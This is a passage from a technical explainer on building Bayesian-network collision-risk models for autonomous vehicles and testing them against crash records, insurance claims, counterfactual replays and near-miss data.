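The size of the effect depends on the curve used to relate impact speed to the risk of death. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combined 20 studies and put the risk at 5% at 30 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. These results imply risks of about 6% and 47% for the two manoeuvres, a factor of eight instead of 20. Fifteen of the studies didn't correct for samples that contain too many severe crashes, which may explain some of the gap.

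### How fast the tables grow

Narrower categories need more probabilities. If a variable has r values and each of its k parents has m values, its table has m^k columns, one for every combination of the parents' values. The probabilities in a column add up to 1, so someone has to supply r − 1 of them, or (r − 1)m^k in total. For an injury variable with three values (none, serious, fatal) and five parents:

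| Values per parent | Columns | Probabilities to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 243 | 486 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Some parents can't be left out. In Monfort and Mueller's data, increasing speed from 24 to 56 km/h raises the risk of a serious or fatal injury from 9% to 52% for a vehicle with the front height of a typical car, and from 11% to 91% for a vehicle with the front height of a typical pickup truck. The effect of speed depends on front height, so the table needs a column for each combination of the two.

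Finer steps also slow the calculation. Kozlov and Koller say that computing time grows as the number of values per variable raised to a power that measures how tightly the variables are connected. In practical networks this power can be as high as 20, in which case doubling the number of values would multiply the computing time by about a million.

### When the counts run out

Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, 10 of which ended in a collision. If the conditional probability table has 1,024 columns, there are about ten encounters per column on average, and at least 1,014 columns contain no collisions. If the table has 100,000 columns, at least 90,000 contain no encounters.

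Using the raw frequencies would put a zero in almost every column that has any data. A zero is a strong claim, because updating multiplies probabilities, and no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. The usual remedy is a *Dirichlet prior*, which adds imaginary counts to the real ones. If a column has N encounters, nⱼ of them with outcome j, and the modeller adds αⱼ imaginary ones for each outcome, the estimate is

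P(outcome j) = (nⱼ + αⱼ) / (N + α₁ + … + αᵣ)

The imaginary counts can matter far more than the data. This table shows the estimated probability of a collision under three priors:

| Imaginary counts (collision, no collision) | Empty column | 10 encounters, no collision | 10 encounters, 1 collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
| 0.001, 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.091 |
| 0.1, 99.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |

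Adding 1 to every count gives a collision a probability of 50% wherever there are no data, so it is not a neutral choice. The other two priors start from the overall rate of one in 1,000 and differ in how quickly data change the estimate. In the middle column of results, the highest estimate is about 900 times the lowest, although both use the same ten encounters. If a column has no data, its probabilities come only from the modeller's assumptions, and the finished table does not distinguish it from a column based on thousands of encounters.

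A better prior can come from similar cases. In *Modelling dependable systems using hybrid Bayesian networks*, Neil, Tailor and colleagues (2007) estimated the failure rates of two untested subsystems as 0.0018 and 0.00081 failures per hour. For each, they used data from three related subsystems, with eight tests on each. A modeller could treat "light rain" and "heavy rain" columns in the same way, but this assumes that the columns are alike. If only heavy rain blinds the camera, borrowing data from light rain will hide the danger.

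### Step length and summed risk

Mokhtari and Wagner's route formula adds up risk second by second, but its accident probability doesn't depend on the length of the step.

Take a ten-minute journey with two pedestrians always nearby, a loss of $10 million for each, and an accident probability of one in a billion per step:

| Step | Number of steps | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 600 | $12 |
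| 0.5 seconds | 1,200 | $24 |
| 1/7.5 seconds | 4,500 | $90 |

Halving the step doubles the calculated risk of the same journey. This doesn't change the ranking of routes if every route uses the same step, as in the simulation, but it can change the decision when the vehicle compares risk with something else. For example, if a detour avoids all pedestrians but costs $15 in lost time, the risk in the first row is too low to justify the detour, while the risk in the second row is high enough.

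The correct method uses a rate λ per second, as with component failures. If p is the probability of an accident in a step of length Δt, then

λ = −ln(1 − p) / Δt

and a step of any other length s has probability 1 − e^(−λs). With the one-second figure as the starting point, the half-second probability is half of one in a billion, and the total is $12 again. For a journey whose rate changes,

P(at least one accident) = 1 − e^(−(λ₁Δt₁ + λ₂Δt₂ + …))

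The formula gives almost the same result as adding the probabilities when they are tiny, but not when they are large. For example, adding a probability of 0.2 for each of ten seconds gives 2, which is impossible, while the formula gives 0.89.

Tables that link one moment to the next need a similar conversion. In the junction example, drivers kept their intention from one half second to the next with probability 0.95. If an engineer switches to steps of a tenth of a second but leaves the probability at 0.95, the probability that a driver has the same intention half a second later falls to 0.80. The correct probability for the shorter step is about 0.99.

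### Counting the same collision twice

Short-term predictors often calculate the probability that two road users overlap at a given moment. These probabilities can't be added across moments or treated as independent, because an overlap may be part of a collision that began earlier, as *On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots* (2018) points out.

Suppose two cars have a 0.3 probability of colliding at a crossing, and would overlap for half a second if they did. A model with ten steps a second gives a 0.3 probability of overlap at each of five successive steps. The probability of a collision is still 0.3 however many steps there are, but adding the five values gives 1.5, and treating the steps as independent gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. With twenty steps a second, treating them as independent gives 0.97.

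The calculation therefore needs the rate of *first* contact, given that no collision has happened yet. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) derives an upper bound for the collision rate and integrates it over time. An approximate version is simple enough for a car's onboard computer, and its results nearly matched those of numerical integration in the scenarios tested.

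*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) approximates the collision rate from the overlap probability at each moment, because an exact rate would require the joint distribution of all future collisions. The method worked well in racing tests, but it could still overestimate the risk for cars that stay close together for a long time if it treats each moment as a new chance of a crash.

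### What happens between steps

DriveFI, the fault-testing tool, divides time into 7.5 steps a second to match its slowest sensor. In one of Jha and colleagues' examples, a vehicle travels at a motorway speed of 33.5 m/s, so it moves 4.5 m between steps, about the length of a car. Another car changes lanes and cuts the safety potential (the distance available minus the distance needed to stop) from 20 m to 2 m. If the other car were stationary and the vehicle didn't brake, the safety potential would fall from 2 m at one step to −2.5 m at the next. The model would skip the moment when the safety potential reached zero, which is the last moment when braking could prevent a collision.

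The driving software in the same example updates 30 times a second, so four of its decisions fall within one step of the network. The network cannot exactly represent a fault that lasts for only one decision. Shorter steps would fix this, but they require new probabilities and more calculation.

For component failures, engineers can avoid steps altogether. Marquez, Neil and Fenton (2010), in *Improved reliability modeling using Bayesian networks and dynamic discretization*, make the time of failure itself a continuous variable. An AND gate then fails at the latest of its inputs' failure times, and an OR gate at the earliest. In the braking example, the system fails at

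min(controller, max(camera, lidar))

where each name stands for the time at which that part fails. This suits parts that fail once and stay broken, but it is less useful for traffic, where drivers can change their minds.

### Choosing categories for the decision

No table can have fine categories everywhere, so boundaries should go where the decision changes. A car that can brake at up to 6.5 m/s² must act differently when stopping in time requires more than that. The categories "10 to 15 m/s" and "15 to 20 m away" include both cases, because the car needs only 2.5 m/s² to stop from 10 m/s in 20 m, but 7.5 m/s² to stop from 15 m/s in 15 m.

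A better variable is the required deceleration, v²/(2d), where v is the speed and d is the distance, with a category boundary at 6.5 m/s². Replacing speed and distance with this one parent also shrinks the conditional probability table. But the boundary is only right for braking on a dry road. On ice it might be 2 m/s², and swerving would need a different variable. Anyone who reuses the network for another decision has to check the categories again.

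Collisions are rare, which makes it harder to choose the boundaries between intervals. *A discretization procedure for rare events in Bayesian networks* (Zwirglmaier and Straub, 2015) uses a linear approximation of the reliability problem and finds the best intervals for that approximation. The method should work best when the border between safety and failure is nearly straight. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a straight line would fit it only over a limited range.

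### Dynamic discretisation

Another approach is to let the computer move the boundaries. Modellers who fix them in advance don't know where the probability will end up once evidence arrives. Neil and colleagues' method, *dynamic discretisation*, repeats the calculation with better intervals each time:

1. Group the variables into overlapping clusters for efficient updating (a "junction tree"), and choose some initial intervals.
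2. Calculate every probability table for those intervals.
3. Enter the evidence and update the network.
4. Read off the distribution of each variable and estimate the error that its intervals cause.
5. If the error is too large, split the intervals that contribute most to it.
6. Recalculate the tables and update again.
7. Stop when the result is accurate enough.

The error measure is *relative entropy*. If f is the true density and g is the version that is flat within each interval, it is

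D(f‖g) = ∫ f(x) log(f(x)/g(x)) dx

The true density is unknown, so the computer uses Kozlov and Koller's upper bound on the error in each interval, which they calculate from the density's mean, maximum and minimum there. Suppose the density of impact speed ranges from 0.001 to 0.003 per km/h between 30 and 40 km/h, with a mean of 0.002, and from 0.01 to 0.09 per km/h between 40 and 50 km/h, with a mean of 0.05. The bounds are 0.003 and 0.18 respectively, so the computer splits the 40–50 km/h interval first.

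Neil and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known solution, in which a system fails five times in 2,000 hours. After 50 rounds, the estimated failure rate was 0.00249 per hour, compared with an exact value of 0.0025. They also report a probability of 0.244 that the system will survive 600 hours, but this is the probability that the *mean* time between failures exceeds 600 hours. The probability of surviving 600 hours is 0.27.

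In an earlier draft of the paper, Neil, Tailor and colleagues apply the method to a moving object with a position sensor that sometimes fails and recovers. The sensor's errors have a standard deviation of about 3 units when it works and 32 when it is faulty. In a simulation, the probability that the sensor was working fell from 99% to 4% when it reported position 10 and the object was really at 31. The probability then rose to 31% as the readings improved. Fixed categories 20 units wide would have made a working sensor much harder to recognise.

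Kozlov and Koller found that, for a bell curve, equal intervals gave about ten times the error of the same number of adaptive ones and needed about five times as many intervals to reach the same accuracy. Unlike Neil and colleagues' method, theirs divides several variables jointly instead of one at a time. For a density with a sharp ridge in five dimensions, joint division reduced the number of regions by a factor of about ten.

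Predefined intervals can also make a model hard to extend. *Improved Bayesian Networks for Software Project Risk Assessment*, by Fenton, Radliński and Neil, describes rebuilding a model of software defects with dynamic discretisation for this reason.

Choosing intervals to reduce relative entropy can represent rare, severe collisions poorly, because relative entropy gives little weight to improbable regions, however much harm they contain. If impacts above 60 km/h have a probability of one in a million, splitting that interval hardly reduces the relative entropy, so the computer may leave it whole even though most of the deaths occur in it. Kozlov and Koller warn that intervals chosen for likely situations can give large errors when the evidence is unlikely. Entering the rare event as evidence makes the computer refine the intervals around it, but the engineer has to know which rare events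 to enter.

Lin (2015), in *Performing Bayesian Risk Aggregation using Discrete Approximation Algorithms with Graph Factorization*, emphasises that tables grow exponentially with the number of parents. In Lin's example of adding two uncertain quantities, the error fell from about 0.01 after two rounds to 0.001 after 16. A vehicle that decides several times a second may not have time for 16 rounds.

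### Continuous distributions and brakes at their limit

A network can also keep its variables continuous. The most convenient kind, used in DriveFI, gives each variable a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of its parents' values. Jha and colleagues chose this form because it is easy to train and numerically stable when probabilities are small. It has no category boundaries, and it needs one weight per parent instead of a table column for every combination of parent values.

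The price is that every relation has to be a straight line. Take a car on ice that can brake at no more than 2 m/s². Light braking works as it would on a dry road, where deceleration is 6.5 m/s² times the brake command (from 0 to 1). Above a command of about 0.31, pressing harder achieves nothing. The best straight line through the origin for commands spread evenly over the range has a slope of 2.9:

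| Brake command | Actual deceleration | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1.0 | 2.0 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |

The line underestimates how well the car brakes under gentle braking and overestimates it in an emergency stop. From 15 m/s, it predicts that the car will stop in 39 m, but the car needs 56 m. More data won't fix this, because the line has the wrong shape.

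A weighted sum also can't represent two variables that multiply each other's effects. A given steering angle turns a car three times as fast at 30 m/s as at 10 m/s, but in a linear network it adds the same amount to the turning rate at any speed. A bell curve has only one peak, so if a driver will either brake at 4 m/s² or not brake at all, the curve may be centred on 2 m/s², a rate at which the driver will almost certainly not brake.

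Adding a yes-or-no parent for "brakes" solves that last problem by giving each case its own bell curve. But according to Kozlov and Koller, the standard version of these networks doesn't allow arrows in the other direction, from a continuous variable to one with categories. Their example is a fire alarm that responds to the concentration of smoke, and the same rule excludes an arrow from distance to a yes-or-no variable for collision. DriveFI avoids this restriction by calculating the stopping distance outside the network.

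*Inference in hybrid Bayesian networks using mixtures of polynomials* describes more flexible shapes. It reports earlier work that replaces a curved relation with several straight pieces, and proposes building probability densities from pieces of polynomials. Two straight pieces, one rising to 2 m/s² and one flat, would describe the icy brakes exactly. However, combining many pieces can take a lot of computation. When a network uses sums of bell curves, the number of terms multiplies at each stage of the calculation and can grow exponentially. *A Review of Inference Algorithms for Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2018) notes that networks mixing continuous variables and categories may have no closed-form solution. Random simulation still works in those cases, though the probability of rare collisions remains hard to estimate.

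## Testing risk models against crash records

Treating sensor failures as independent makes the calculated risk too low, and coarse categories can make it too high or too low. To measure the overall error, engineers have to compare the model's predictions with recorded crashes. They can check whether it predicts the right number of crashes, ranks dangerous moments above safe ones, and gives probabilities that match how often crashes occur.

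### Totals, ranking and calibration

To check the *total*, engineers add up the model's crash probabilities over all the driving. This gives an expected number of crashes, E, which they compare with the actual number, O. Two models can be compared by the penalty

E − O ln E

which comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. Lower is better. If there were 64 crashes, a model that predicted 60 has a penalty 7.3 lower than one that predicted 100. A count of 64 is therefore about 1,500 times (e^7.3) as probable if the true average is 60 as if it is 100.

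Good *ranking* means that crashes are more frequent where the predicted risk is higher. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen crash had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen crash-free encounter, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The predictions should all come from the same time before possible contact, say 2 seconds, because almost any model can predict a collision a tenth of a second before impact.

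A model has good *calibration* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To check this, engineers take one prediction per encounter, group encounters with similar predictions, and compare each group's average prediction with the share that ended in a crash. The log penalty combines calibration and how well the model separates dangerous encounters from safe ones into a single number. It adds −ln p for each crash and −ln(1 − p) for each encounter without one, where p is the predicted probability of a crash.

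The better-known Brier score, the average of (p − y)² with y = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, is a poor choice for rare events. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 ends in a crash. A model that always predicts one in 1,000 has a Brier score less than 1% worse than one that always predicts the true rate, but its log penalty is 66% worse. A model that always predicts zero has a barely worse Brier score, but its log penalty becomes infinite at the first crash.

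Passing one test doesn't imply passing the others. Suppose a fleet records 900,000 easy encounters, of which 90 end in a crash, and 100,000 hard ones, of which 100 do. Four models predict as follows:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Predicted total | AUC | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 190 | 0.71 | 1,710 |
| B | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 190 | 0.50 | 1,818 |
| C | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 190 | 0.29 | 1,878 |
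| D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,900 | 0.71 | 2,987 |

Model B gives every encounter a 0.019% probability of a crash. It is calibrated, since that is the share of all encounters that end in a crash, but it doesn't help a vehicle decide when to brake. Model C predicts the right total number of crashes but ranks the encounters in reverse order of risk. Model D ranks them as well as model A does, but its probabilities are ten times too high, so a vehicle that used them to calculate expected loss would brake far too often.

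### What 64 crashes can settle

The best independent count of AV crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 64 crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

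A low crash rate is evidence that a vehicle is safe, but not that a model of its risk is accurate. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 203 crashes, and they had far fewer. A model that predicted 203 would have been badly wrong, though it would have looked excellent if the cars had crashed at the human rate.

A count of 64 crashes is compatible with a true average between 49 and 82, so it can check a model's predicted total to within about 25%. Fewer of these crashes are useful for testing a model of the vehicle's own actions and malfunctions. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 and possibly in another five, and the car was standing still in 28. Even if all ten are counted, the true average could be anywhere from 5 to 18, so a prediction could be wrong by nearly a factor of two and still pass.

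Predictions of fatal crashes can hardly be tested. Human drivers in the comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would give an average of 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

For any kind of event that hasn't happened yet, there is a simple upper bound. If the true rate is r per mile, the probability of no events in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below

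3 / N

If autonomous vehicles drive 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on their fatal crash rate is 0.06 per million miles, almost three times the human rate of 0.022. They would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that their rate is below the human one.

More miles have accumulated since then. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death against 0.21. The table shows which predicted totals would be compatible with these records (the first and last counts follow from Waymo's percentages):

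| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Compatible averages (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 157 to 212 |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 4 to 17 |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 3 to 14 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.6 to 9 |

A model's total for injury crashes can now be checked against crash records to within about 15%, but two models could both fit the records even if their forecasts of serious crashes differ by a factor of ten. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles. The 3/N upper bound on the rate is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15, so the record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. But it can't be used to distinguish a model that predicts one serious crash in those miles from one that predicts 0.01.

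Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Comparisons for individual cities have the same problem. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues counted only two Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles. That put Waymo's rate 3% above the human one, but the true rate could have been from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

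### What counts as a crash

The federal order that supplies the AV data originally covered any physical contact, including a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1,000 ($300 in Arizona). An amendment in June 2025 brought the two thresholds closer.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by reading the reports. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those in which the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or no real crash took place. For the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79. Waymo's driverless rate depends heavily on where the line goes:

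| Reports included | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 |
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.45 |

A risk model therefore needs the same definition of a collision as the record it is tested against. If the model counts every contact and engineers compare its total with the 64, it will seem to predict almost six times too many crashes even if it is exactly right.

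Teoh and colleagues say that reading every report by hand won't be sustainable as fleets grow. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) attempts to automate such work by converting police crash narratives into probabilities. If each of the 39 "maybe" cases had a well-calibrated probability of 0.5, for example, the expected count would be 25 + 39 × 0.5 = 44.5.

Crашes and crashed vehicles are also easy to confuse. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The 3.3 figure is the right comparison for a fleet, whose crash rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes. A model calibrated to the lower figure would predict too few crashes per vehicle.

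### Unreported crashes and different roads

According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), people fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes. These missing crashes make the human crash rate too low, so the AV looks worse by comparison.

Unreported crashes distort any network that learns from police records. Waymo cites federal estimates that drivers fail to report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. If 20 of every 100 crashes injure someone, police records would include about 32 of the 80 crashes with only property damage and 13.6 of the 20 with injuries. A network trained on those records would put the probability of injury in a crash at about 30% instead of 20%.

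Location can matter even more. For San Francisco, the human injury-crash rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's comparison. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, because it raises the rate by a factor of about 1.5. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both leave out freeways. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymo crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so the two groups probably drove on different mixes of streets even within the same area.

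Waymo's car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. This explains part of the low injury rate, but probably not most of it. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers.

### Old miles and new software

Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Newer software may explain the drop, but so could chance, because the 2023 figure comes from only 16 crashes.

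Testing a risk model against crash records is harder than measuring a safety record, because a model of the current software should predict the current version's crash rate. At Waymo's combined rate, a version that had driven 10 million miles would have had about seven injury crashes, a count compatible with an expected number anywhere from 3 to 14. The company will probably replace the version before it has driven enough miles for a precise test.

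### What insurance claims could add

Crash counts don't include the cost of the damage, which a model needs if it expresses risk in money. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that insurers want credible claims data before they price automated miles differently from human-driven ones. NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, says they need data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on the cost of repairs.

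Data on the frequency and severity of claims would let engineers test a model's expected loss directly. A model can predict the total loss correctly while getting both frequency and severity wrong. For example, it might predict 50 claims averaging $4,000 when there are 25 averaging $8,000, and both total $200,000. Repair costs matter because AVs carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a bump that would only scratch an ordinary car can lead to a large bill.

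Waymo cites a study covering 25 million miles, in which its service had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars. These results measure the vehicle's safety, but to test a risk model, engineers would need to match each claim to what the model predicted before the crash.

### Crashes that the warning prevented

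Testing a risk model would be difficult even with perfect crash records, because a vehicle that acts on a warning may prevent the crash that would have confirmed it.

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 20% probability of a collision in each of 1,000 encounters if the car holds its speed. The car brakes every time and prevents 95% of the collisions, so 10 happen instead of 200. An engineer who compares the predicted 20% with the observed 1% will wrongly conclude that the model overstates the risk by a factor of 20. If braking prevents 99.9% of the collisions, the expected number is 0.2, and the record will probably show no collisions, just as it would if all 1,000 warnings had been false alarms.

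The model predicted P(collision | do(hold speed)), but the log records what happened under do(brake). A fairer test has the model predict the outcome of each available action, then scores only the prediction for the action the car took. In the example, a predicted collision probability of 0.01 under braking would pass. But the prediction for holding speed remains untested, and the vehicle needs both predictions to decide whether braking is worthwhile.

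Developers could also run the model silently in a car that a person drives, so that its warnings have no effect. But people brake for danger too, so the collisions that remain are mostly those in which the driver noticed the danger too late. These collisions are not a fair sample of the situations the model warned about.

A narrower comparison uses the threshold at which the car starts to brake. If the car brakes at a predicted probability of 0.0006, encounters rated 0.00059 and 0.00061 are almost equally dangerous, but the car brakes only in those rated 0.00061. Comparing crash rates just below and just above the threshold would show what braking achieves at that level of risk. This would take tens of thousands of encounters very close to the threshold, and the result wouldn't apply to much riskier encounters, such as those rated 0.2. It would be irresponsible for a company to seek a faster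 answer by having cars deliberately ignore serious warnings on public roads.

### Replaying encounters in simulation

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction must learn from events that did not happen. One way is to remove the car's braking from the log of an encounter and simulate the next few seconds. If a model assigns a collision probability of 0.2 to each of 1,000 encounters, and 200 of them end in a simulated collision, the prediction appears correct.

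As in other simulations built on recorded traffic, the other road users in the replay may not react to what the car does. If the other driver would have swerved or stopped in time in half of the 200 collisions, the true probability is 0.1, and the prediction of 0.2 was twice as high as it should have been, even though it matched the replay. Recorded paths can also include reactions to the car's braking. If a pedestrian kept walking because the car slowed down, they will still walk in front of it in a replay where it doesn't brake.

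Simulated people who react would be more realistic, but if they follow the same rules that the Bayesian network assumes, as in Hamlet and Crane's test, agreement between the simulation and the network is weak evidence that the network is accurate. Replay also repeats the original sensors' errors. If the log contains only the objects the car detected, the simulation will omit any pedestrian whom every sensor missed.

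Engineers can partly check a simulator by leaving the braking in and comparing its results with what happened, including the few collisions. If the results don't match, engineers shouldn't trust its predictions of what would have happened without the braking, although a match doesn't guarantee that those predictions are right.

Replay can also test whether a real crash could have been avoided. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is evidence that the software would avoid many crashes that people have. Because the sample contained only crashes, the results can't be used to estimate how often the software would cause new ones, or to check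 whether events given a probability of 0.2 happen about one time in five.

### Updating the accident rate as conditions change

A fleet's average crash rate may not apply to a car that drives mainly in difficult conditions. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, therefore estimates the accident rate and the mix of conditions separately. If θᵢ is the probability of an accident per mile in condition i, and ψᵢ is the share of miles driven in that condition, the overall probability per mile is

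θ = ψ₁θ₁ + ψ₂θ₂ + … + ψₙθₙ

Both parts start from a prior and change with the records, much like the imaginary counts for probability tables. After Nᵢ miles and rᵢ accidents in condition i, the estimates become

θᵢ = (αᵢ + rᵢ) / (αᵢ + βᵢ + Nᵢ)

ψᵢ = (aᵢ + Nᵢ) / (sum of all the a's and N's)

where αᵢ, βᵢ and aᵢ describe the prior. (Popov calculates whole distributions, of which these are the averages.) The method's main idea is to use different data for the two parts. Each car estimates its own mix from its own miles, but takes the accident rates from the records of the whole fleet.

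Popov illustrates this with five cars that drive 100 miles each in five conditions. The priors are invented and far more pessimistic than real accident rates, with an overall average of 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles. Car 1 spends 7 miles in the most dangerous condition and car 3 spends 45. Popov's inputs give these averages:

| Accidents per 1,000 miles | Own records only | Own mix, fleet accident rates |
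|---|---|---|
| Car 1, no accidents in the fleet | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Car 3, no accidents in the fleet | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Car 1, after two accidents by car 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Car 3, after its two accidents | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Car 3's estimate rises from 2.3 even without accidents, because the evidence that it spends so much time in the worst condition outweighs its 100 safe miles. The fleet's average of 2.5 without accidents would hide the difference between the two cars. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use such estimates to warn or recall only the cars whose driving conditions take them past a safety limit.

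Sharing records is even more important at realistic accident rates. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, a car that drives 50,000 miles a year crashes about once every 16 years, so its own crash record is practically useless. Even with the fleet's record, the estimate for a rare combination such as snow at night will mostly reflect the prior.

The calculation assumes that accident rates in different conditions are statistically independent. A software fault could easily raise the rate in several conditions at once, and Popov shows that allowing for positive correlation makes high overall rates more probable. The method also requires every mile to be assigned to the right condition. Popov found no sufficiently detailed field data in American, British or German accident databases, so the method's benefits are untested outside the invented examples.

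Popov's method estimates how safe the vehicle is, but it can't predict what will happen if the vehicle changes lanes now. It helps with testing because engineers can compare predicted and actual crashes in each condition. If a network predicts 50 crashes in dry weather and 10 in rain, and the real numbers are 30 and 30, its total is right, but comparing each condition separately would show that it underestimates the danger of rain.

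### Networks learned from crash reports

Several researchers have built Bayesian networks from crash reports instead of expert judgement. *Modeling Automated Vehicle Crashes with a Focus on Vehicle At-Fault, Collision Type* (2022) uses 333 AV crashes in California between January 2017 and October 2021. The AV was at fault in 14.4% of them, and someone was injured in 15.6%. According to the network, injury was considerably more likely when the AV was at fault. If fault and injury were unrelated, seven or eight of the 333 crashes would involve both, so the finding probably depends on a few cases.

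Novat, Kidando and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative study of collision types between automated and conventional vehicles*, compared 127 AV crashes with 865 nearby crashes of conventional vehicles and reported that AVs were 43% more likely to be in rear-end crashes. That figure applies only once a crash has happened and doesn't measure risk per mile. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of front-to-rear crashes per mile was 70% lower than human drivers'. Rear-end crashes can make up a larger share of a vehicle's crashes and still be less frequent if it has far fewer crashes overall.

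The abstracts of both papers report associations but no score on held-out crashes, which are crashes the network didn't learn from. Such a score is essential with so few data. High accuracy alone means little, because a network that always predicted "no injury" would be right for 84.4% of the 333 crashes. Always predicting a 15.6% probability of injury gives a Brier score of 0.132, and a useful network has to score lower than that on new crashes.

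*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity* comes closer to such a test, though its models are hierarchical regressions, not Bayesian networks. The paper selects models partly by leave-one-out scores, which estimate how well a model would predict each crash after being fitted to all the others. This guards against choosing a model that fits the recorded crashes but predicts new ones poorly. However, the best-scoring model's probabilities may still be poorly calibrated.

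A larger test is now possible because NHTSA (2026) identified 1,493 separate AV crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. If researchers trained a network on the earliest 80% and tested it on the rest, they would have about 300 test cases. Roughly 13% of the crashes in the IIHS sample caused injuries, which suggests the test set would include about 39 injury crashes. That is enough to check the predicted number of injury crashes to within about a third. Splitting by date is better than splitting at random because it tests the network on newer software. Researchers have to remove duplicates first, or the same crash could end up in both the training and the test data.

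There are far more crash records for human drivers than for AVs. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2022) draws on a federal database of about 150,000 crashes and uses Bayesian networks to specify scenarios for testing AVs. Where people crash is a sensible starting point for tests, but AVs don't get drunk or tired and may fail where people don't.

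All these networks are trained only on crashes, so they can estimate the probability of an injury given a crash but not the probability of a crash. Estimating the latter would require records of crash-free driving in the same conditions. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that the federal crash reports lack mileage, and Waymo is the only company in the IIHS study that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Near misses are much more common than crashes, but estimating their probability also requires a count of the miles driven without incident.

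## Testing risk models against near misses

Crash counts are too small to check most of what a risk model predicts, so engineers also use *near misses*, which traffic researchers call conflicts. A near miss is an encounter that came close to a collision by some stated measure. Suppose a Bayesian network predicts 200 near misses and 0.1 crashes in a fleet's next 100,000 encounters. If the fleet then records 260 near misses and no crashes, the network's near-miss probabilities are almost certainly too low. The lack of crashes doesn't help check the crash prediction, since the network gave that result a 90% chance.

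If every crash starts as a near miss, then

P(crash) = P(near miss) × P(crash | near miss)

Counting near misses checks only the first factor. Researchers disagree about how far near misses are a guide to the second.

### Three measures of closeness

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. For a car closing in on something ahead,

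TTC = gap / closing speed

The *braking needed* to avoid an impact is

closing speed² / (2 × gap)

*Post-encroachment time* (PET) applies when two road users' paths cross. It is the time between the first user leaving the shared area and the second entering it.

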